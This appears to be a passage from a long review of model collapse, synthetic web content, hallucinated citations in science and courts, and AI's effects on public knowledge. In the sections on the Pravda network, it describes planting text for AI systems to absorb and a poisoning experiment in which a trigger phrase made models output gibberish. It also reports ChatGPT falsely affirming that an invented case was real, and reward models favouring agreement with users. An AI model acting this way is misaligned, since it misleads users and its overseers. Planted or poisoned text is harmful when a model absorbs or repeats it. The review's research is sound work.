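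These results do not show that the generated stories were as good as new ones, because the models under accumulation also trained for longer, each making one pass over a larger pool. When the researchers used a fifth of the stories and went over them three times, the first model reached 1.99, better than the 2.28 of the fourth model under accumulation, which had processed more text. Repeating the originals was evidently a better use of training time than adding generated stories. The originals were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories.

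Image generators were harder to protect. When a variational autoencoder was trained on photographs of celebrities, replacing the data each round eventually led it to generate a single generic face. Accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces. The model could still represent glasses, since it reproduced them when given a photograph that had them. In a model that generates the shapes of molecules, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds.

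### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether the celebrity faces collapsed under accumulation depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight meanings of the term:

- a catastrophic rise in error on real data
- any rise in that error
- error that grows without limit
- variety that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how error falls as data grow
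- the loss or blending of whole categories
- the loss of rare material
- output unlike anything in the real data

Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator under accumulation, and its error doubled by the fifth round before levelling off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

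Shumailov and colleagues' proof about bell curves mixes two meanings of "model collapse", since the curve's spread shrinks and its distance from the original curve grows. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders away, not because the spread shrinks.

They then give more weight to forecasts from studies that closely match how companies pretrain their largest models. Computing power and data have been growing (Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 and 15 trillion for Llama 3), filtering has improved, and synthetic text is added to the human text on the web rather than replacing it. They therefore do not expect error to grow catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose some rare material and some categories, though they cannot say how much or how fast.

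One argument for worrying less about model collapse is that total collapse would be slow. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample, the expected number of generations until only one category remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data. With perhaps a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. But rare facts can still disappear in the first generation.

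Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and the weighting by realism is their own judgement. Their complaint about definitions is easier to accept, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

### What a limit on error leaves out

Even if the error stops growing under accumulation, it can still be large. After ten generations in the regression example, it is about 15 times the error that the same amount of real data would leave. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also objects that accumulation takes in too much synthetic data and so produces a worse final model than real data alone.

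Accumulation also assumes that the training budget grows with the pool. The tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. A developer with a fixed budget would have to draw a sample from the pool. If nobody added new human text, the original would make up 10% of that sample in the tenth generation and 1% in the hundredth. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to level off under these conditions too, but when they wrote, no theory explained why. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), an earlier analysis, concluded that training should use considerably less generated data than original data.

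Budgets have grown, and the leading companies already have large collections of text from before ChatGPT. These limit the damage to old knowledge but contain nothing about later events. Le's work with invented people who moved house showed that a model relying on older material will name the old city. Developers need recent human text, but on the web it is mixed with unlabelled generated text.

### How much human text is enough

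Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this unlabelled mixture. They estimate the centre and spread of a bell curve in several dimensions. In round t they add a batch of n_t samples, of which an expected share α_t comes from the latest fitted curve and the rest from the true one. They then fit a new curve to everything collected so far, N_(t+1) samples in all, treating real and generated samples alike. The estimates converge on the truth if and only if

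Σ (1 − α_t)·n_t/N_(t+1) = ∞.

Each term is the real data added in that round as a share of the whole pool. If all the batches are the same size, a new batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1/t. A constant 1% of real data in each batch is then enough, because 0.01·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit. The real share of each batch can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough. A share that shrinks like 1/ln t still works, but one that shrinks like 1/√t leaves a permanent error.

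The title is accurate, but convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error in the estimated centre falls as fast as it would with real data, apart from a constant factor. If more than half is generated, the squared error falls in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)). Halving it then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10^15 times as much when 99% is. That factor is roughly the estimated number of tokens in all public text. A developer who will train ten more models can therefore take little reassurance from a theorem about infinitely many rounds.

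The proof also assumes that the generated samples follow the fitted curve faithfully, whereas developers often sample at a low temperature. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, include temperature. In their analysis, a model that keeps learning from a mixture settles where

τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) = 0.

Here θ₀ stands for the probabilities in human text, θ for the model's probabilities, τ(θ) for those probabilities after temperature is applied, and μ for the number of human examples added per generated example.

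In the professor example, human text uses "he" 70% of the time and the temperature is 0.5. Without fresh human text in the training data, the share of "he" approaches 100%. Adding human text stops the drift, but the share is still biased above 70%. It settles at about 72% with nine human examples for every generated one, 83% with equal amounts, and 97% with one human example for every nine generated.

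Marchi and colleagues also derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability, and conclude that it is higher than earlier work implied. At a temperature of 1, the guarantee requires more than eight human examples per generated one for two equally likely outcomes, and more than two million if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in 1,000. Yet at that temperature their equation leads to the human distribution with any positive amount of human data, provided training introduces no errors. The ratio is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, and is not an estimate of how much human text developers need.

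### Models that learn from one another

Text on the web comes from many models, so a model's training data may include its competitors' output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its error to the error it would have with the same amount of natural data grows without limit.

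A source of training data is stable if it never changes, as with human data or a model that developers no longer update. If a group of models keeps retraining without data from a stable source, either directly or through other models, its errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues show that every model in such a group collapses, as does every model that keeps learning from one of them.

If three models train only on one another, and a fourth trains on 95% human text and 5% text from one of the three, the fourth also collapses, because 5% of an error that grows without limit also grows without limit. But a model can train entirely on synthetic data and remain stable if its teacher has a stable source, as is usually the case when a small model learns from a larger one.

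The proofs cover what happens to linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators after unlimited rounds of training. The closed group is also an extreme case, since companies that collect text from the web all receive some human text, and under this theorem their models would not collapse. The result is more relevant to specialised fields, such as medical records, where developers might pass synthetic datasets around without returning to patients' data.

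### Filtering and verification

Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much developers would gain if they could recognise generated text and remove it. The gain stays limited when generated samples are a minority of each batch, but keeps growing with the amount of data when they are the majority. In one simulation, a pool of a million samples, about 100,000 of them real, was only about as informative as 100 real samples alone.

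Their experiment with an image generator partly matched the theory. They trained it repeatedly on small pictures, an unlabeled mix of real and generated ones. Discarding the generated pictures would have improved the final quality much more when they made up 75% of each batch than when they made up 25%. Contrary to the theory, quality stopped improving after some rounds when the generated share was high. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may explain this.

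Detection is the difficult part. Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to screen a collection of text before training, without knowing which model might have produced it. It combines three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequencies of rare phrases fall off
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is, since they tend to disagree less about generated text

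It then computes how far these values lie from those of text written before generative AI became common.

Human writing can also be repetitive, so SynthSentry can mistake it for synthetic text. With a simple threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of clean collections, it flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopaedic ones. A better way of setting the threshold brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every field, although most of these texts came from templates instead of real documents. In the main ranking test, vocabulary alone did slightly better than the combined score, but the contamination consisted of crude, repetitive sentences that the researchers had written. Fluent text from a leading model would be much harder to detect.

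Removing too much data also reduces what a model learns. Myakala and colleagues mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% contaminated, then deleted the most suspicious parts before training a small model. Deleting up to 60% made no difference to what the model learned. Deleting 75% removed some of the facts, and the model's recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 88% to 63% in the other.

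A developer can instead check whether a text is correct, regardless of where it came from. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a set of problems are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Almost 97% of the accepted solutions are correct. A model trained on them learns from better data than its predecessor could produce unaided, because the checker adds information the predecessor lacked. Myakala and colleagues cite research in which training on synthetic data regained the normal benefits of scale when the data could be verified.

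Filtering synthetic data helps only to the extent that the filter is accurate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse. For example, a reward model that scores agreeing with users above correcting them would fill the next training set with agreeable responses. Even an accurate checker can make the data less varied if it accepts only solutions in a familiar form. Outside mathematics and programming, checking a claim usually requires finding a reliable source, which is work the developer hoped to avoid by using synthetic data.

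### Synthetic text in pretraining

Developers also put synthetic text into pretraining on purpose, and the results depend on how they make it. The best systematic evidence comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which compared rephrased web pages with newly generated textbook-style material. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training on textbook-style material alone led to notably higher loss in many subjects.

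If the harm comes from missing information, rephrasing existing text should do less damage than generating text from scratch. A model that rephrases a page about a village church takes its facts from the page, while a model that writes a textbook chapter without a source has to supply the facts itself and will tend to produce common ones. Rephrasing can still introduce errors, but rare facts are more likely to survive.

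These results cover a single round of synthetic data. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that repeated training on purely synthetic data brings diminishing and eventually negative returns, and that a model is more fragile if its synthetic data come from a few sources instead of many. Companies rarely publish how much of their largest models' pretraining data is synthetic, so outsiders cannot tell how close the training of those models comes to these conditions.

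### Whether a deployed model has degraded

In all the experiments described here, the researchers contaminated the training data themselves. None of the experiments traces a decline in a commercial model to generated text that its developer collected from the web by accident. Benchmark scores have meanwhile risen sharply, which is hard to reconcile with a catastrophic decline. A smaller loss could still have gone unnoticed, because better training methods and more computing power could outweigh it, and few benchmarks test the rare material that models should lose first.

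Xie and Hu list signs of degradation from synthetic data that developers could monitor. The most frequent tokens become more probable, the text contains fewer distinct phrases, additional data brings smaller improvements, and performance on rare subjects falls early. Each sign could have other causes. Post-training can make a model's wording more uniform without any synthetic web text, and a company might accept worse knowledge of obscure subjects in exchange for a smaller, cheaper model.

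A convincing test of whether generated web pages harm models would need two models of the same design, trained with the same computing budget on recent web text. One corpus would include generated pages in the proportion found on the web, and the other would replace them with human-written pages on the same subjects. Researchers would compare the models' accuracy on facts grouped by how often human sources mention them. A small gap for common facts and a wide gap for rare ones would be strong evidence of harm from contamination. Repeating the test with web text from successive years would show whether the gap was growing.

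Only a few companies could afford this at full scale, and they would first have to identify the human-written pages reliably. A cheaper version could use smaller models and sources with a known history, such as dated archives and edited publications. It would measure the effect of real contamination, which laboratory experiments only simulate, though it would not settle what happens in the largest models.

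## Effects on the web, science, courts and public knowledge

A realistic test of contamination would require knowing what proportion of web pages AI has written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers widely use for training. They estimate that in August 2026 AI had written or edited about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

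### Counting generated pages

Few pages say that AI wrote them, so researchers rely on detectors, which sometimes flag human writing or miss AI text. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages from before 2022, where almost every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught 72% of the texts in a standard set of AI-generated English writing.

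Anyone who knows both error rates can correct a raw count:

true share = (flagged share − f)/(s − f),

where f is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags and s is the share of AI pages that it catches. If a detector with these rates flagged 27% of English-only pages, the true share would be (27 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version, with a second detector for English and error rates that vary with the type of page. Their estimate for pages without any English, 17%, is less secure. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual benchmark, and models from around 2023 had written that text.

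Other studies count different things. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports the share of English pages that Open Pangram flagged, without correcting for errors. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used newly published websites from the Internet Archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite counted articles in which AI had written most of the text, averaging the results of three commercial detectors. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed on average less than 2% of articles that Graphite had generated as a test.

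| Study | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
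| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from whether they count new pages or all pages. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The AI share of all pages can keep rising, because new articles have a higher AI share than the older pages they join.

The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, since both teams used the same detector. Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it detected 72% of AI pages at Pew's settings, correcting for errors would raise the 10% only to about 13%. Pew used a different threshold and analysed the full text of each page, whereas Visokay and colleagues removed menus and similar material and excluded very short pages. These differences probably explain more of the gap than detector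 errors do. Pew's figure of 35% covers only dated pages, which are just 10 to 15% of pages.

Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other important sites link to them, and found that AI text was most common on the lowest-ranked sites. The AI share was 11.6% in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% in the bottom group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It was about 30% on .com addresses and 6% on .gov and .edu addresses. Graphite reports that articles written mainly by AI seldom appear in Google or ChatGPT results. AI text therefore probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of web pages.

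### Whether generated text is less accurate

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the commercial version of the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. False alarms could explain little of this, since the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, and seven disclosed the use of AI.

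The researchers also checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled wholly AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found fabricated quotes, wrong statistics or other invented claims in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human. This is direct evidence of harm, although the sample is small and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the detector. AI use was also concentrated in small local papers, so less editing may account for part of the difference.

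If the two samples are representative, about 52 of every 1,000 newspaper articles would be wholly generated and about 909 would be written by people. About 21 of the generated articles and 45 of the human ones would contain an invented claim. People would have written most of the articles with false claims, but a generated article would be eight times as likely to contain one.

Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that falsehoods on new websites had increased as AI text spread, although most American adults in their survey believed they had. But their test could have missed a considerable increase. Fifty people each checked claims from five websites, which allows fewer than eight websites for each month of the study. The researchers also compared monthly averages, not AI-written sites directly with human ones. Their result counts against a dramatic rise in false statements, but it doesn't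 contradict the newspaper study.

### Scientific papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated how many biomedical abstracts were written with language models by counting words across 15.1 million abstracts, instead of using detectors, which judge one document at a time. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. They projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its earlier trend, then measured how far actual use exceeded the projection. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so language models must have processed at least about that share. Combining many such words raised the minimum to 13.5% of abstracts.

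An update, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turns this minimum into an estimate. If q is the share of papers containing a word and p is the share expected without language models, then the share of papers that a model helped to write is at least

(q − p)/(1 − p).

The denominator excludes papers that would have used the word anyway, because they cannot show an excess. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, which implies that models helped with at least 25% of them. Large sets of words give higher estimates, and in simulations the best of these came within two percentage points of the true share. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025.

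A paper counts towards the 89% if a model edited any part of it. In passages of equal length, the rate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for descriptions of methods. For 2025 as a whole, it was 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% in English-speaking ones, which suggests that much of the use is for help with language. The estimate assumes that people's own vocabulary has followed its earlier trend. If scientists had picked up "these" from reading AI text, so that 40% of abstracts would now contain it even without AI editing, the minimum estimated from that word would fall from 25% to 17%.

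Invented references are a clearer harm. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of these papers appeared at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. At NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on machine learning, the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned, or about 1% of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

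GPTZero sells the tool it used, but research on computing education found a similar trend. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at one conference rose from three to 17 in a year. The researchers started with 464 suspicious references from a larger set of papers and could confirm only 30 as invented, so an automated count without manual checks would have greatly exaggerated the problem. One reference had a real title and venue, but every listed author was wrong. All were prominent in the field, as one would expect from a model that has learned who typically writes such papers better than who wrote this one.

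An invented reference shows that nobody checked that entry, but the paper's results may still be correct. None of these counts measures how often the results are wrong.

### Court filings

Courts provide a better record of consequences, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation and a judge has to respond. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. In a few of the decisions, the use of AI was unconfirmed. In 2025, shortly after Charlotin added more than 30 cases in May, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported a total of 129 cases in 12 countries. By October 10, 2026, the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

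The database omits fabrications that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It has also grown partly because courts and opposing parties have become more vigilant, so a seventeenfold rise in cases does not necessarily mean that false filings rose as much.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers missed several chances to catch citations that ChatGPT had invented. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit as filed too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers responded with a brief citing several nonexistent decisions, which one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had obtained from ChatGPT. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases. In April Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they submitted fake opinions generated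 by ChatGPT. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 fine and made the lawyers write to the real judges named as authors of the fake opinions. He indicated that he would have seen the matter differently if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

Penalties have since become harsher. A federal judge in New York ended a case because a lawyer filed false AI-generated citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, The Jerusalem Post reports in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Looking up the cited cases would not have exposed the invented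 testimony.

Specialist legal software reduces the risk of hallucination but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time. It also discusses how legal databases represent invented authorities. When a judge quotes a false citation to condemn it, the citation enters the permanent record, where a careless reader or program could mistake it for a real one.

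### How false text returns to users

False text can reach users again through an assistant's training data or through its search results. The search route works best on subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, which researchers call data voids:

1. Someone publishes a false claim, and many obscure sites repeat it in similar words.
2. Reputable outlets ignore the claim because it is obscure or absurd.
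3. A user asks an assistant about it, and the search returns mostly the copies.
4. The assistant summarises what it found, and the repetition looks like agreement.

AI systems can reinforce false stories even when no one is targeting them. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes this happening after fringe outlets had spread the stories. But some operators also appear to publish material specifically for AI systems to absorb, a tactic called LLM grooming. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that publish huge numbers of articles. The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that people are not its main audience.

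In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) later found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to gaps in reliable coverage rather than successful manipulation.

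The tests differed in what they asked and what they counted. NewsGuard chose only stories that the network had spread. According to the Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts presented falsehoods as facts or tried to provoke them, and NewsGuard counted answers that merely warned that a claim was unverified. NewsGuard also kept its prompts secret, so nobody else could repeat the test.

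The two results may therefore be compatible. If neutral questions had produced falsehoods in 5% of answers and the other two-thirds of the prompts in 47%, the overall rate would have been 33%. NewsGuard's figure would then measure how chatbots respond to someone who already believes a false story or wants help spreading it, and the lower figure would be closer to the risk for a curious user. Thirteen prompts are too few to estimate that risk precisely.

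Neither test shows whether planted text has changed a model's parameters. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found the network's articles in Common Crawl and reports that a major open model could sometimes reproduce planted material nearly word for word. This proves that the model was exposed to the material, but a model can recite a text without repeating its claims in answer to an ordinary question. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is very different from changing what they say about the war in Ukraine. Any effect from training would be harder to undo than one from search, however, because a developer cannot easily remove text that a model has already learned from, while a search provider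 can quickly exclude a bad site.

### Fewer public questions and readers

Assistants may also lead people to write less for one another. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Good and bad posts declined alike, so ChatGPT was replacing more than trivial questions.

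Stack Overflow activity was already declining before 2022, so comparison sites are needed to help separate the effect of generative AI from the earlier trend. The site's public data show fewer than 4,000 new questions in December 2025, compared with about 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014. Individual programmers may be better off because they get an answer in seconds, but other people can't find answers given in a private conversation. It is reasonable to predict a future shortage of human answers about new programming tools, but nobody has yet measured one.

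Wikipedia's decline is smaller. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed AI summaries in search results and a shift to social media, but had no comparison group to separate their effects. The foundation fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors, but this is also a forecast.

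Wikipedia's editors have acted faster against AI text than most publishers have. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete an article at once if it showed clear signs of unreviewed model output, such as references to nonexistent works. In March 2026 the English edition prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation. The rule protects readers and also helps developers, who rely on Wikipedia for human-written text.

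### Sameness and knowledge collapse

Even accurate AI text can do harm if it makes people's writing more alike. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays and stories alone, with a model's help, or with the model doing most of the writing. Essays on the same topic were much more alike when the model did most of the writing, but stayed more varied when people led and the model assisted.

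Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones, though similarity was low in both groups. The AI-written sites also used markedly more cheerful language. The study found no significant loss of variety in style, although 83% of the people surveyed believed it was happening. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), however, reports that AI versions of news articles can add variety in meaning but leave out where the information came from.

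Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) models what such narrowing could do to a society. Its subject is what people know, whereas model collapse concerns what models learn. The simulation works roughly as follows:

1. The truth about a subject is a distribution with a common centre and rare tails.
2. People repeatedly choose between a sample from the whole distribution at full price and a cheaper AI sample from the centre only.
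3. Recent samples make up public knowledge, and a sample is worth more to a person if it brings public knowledge closer to the truth.
4. People gradually learn how much each kind of sample is worth and adjust their choices.

If AI covered only one standard deviation on either side of the centre of a bell curve, it would omit about 32% of what there is to know. In the main version of Peterson's model, a 20% discount on AI samples left public knowledge 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did. When people learned faster that rare knowledge was valuable, more of them paid for it and the damage was smaller.

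The model therefore predicts collapse only if AI leaves out the tails and people underestimate what they are missing. The first condition fits the loss of rare material in training experiments, but an assistant with a search engine can also make an obscure paper easier to find. The model also doesn't account for AI that discovers something new. The figure of 2.3 results from the chosen settings and is not an empirical estimate.

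### Dialogues that correct false beliefs

AI can also move people towards the truth. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), they report that three rounds of discussion with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's evidence, reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2% true and none false.

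*Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same group, found that the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence, which makes general deference to AI an unlikely explanation. But in further experiments, published in 2026, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Requiring it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. The benefit therefore depends on the model's instructions, and the people who most need correction may not choose to talk to a model told to disagree with them.

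Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. They point out that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before ChatGPT, and that most people see few of them. The minority who read many seek them out, so a larger supply would change little. The researchers also doubt that better-written or personalised falsehoods would persuade many more people. The Pravda network's tiny readership supports their argument about supply.

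Their argument works best for propaganda, which people can ignore, and less well for errors in answers people have asked for. Schwartz, for example, was looking for real precedents when ChatGPT gave him false ones, which he then cited in court.
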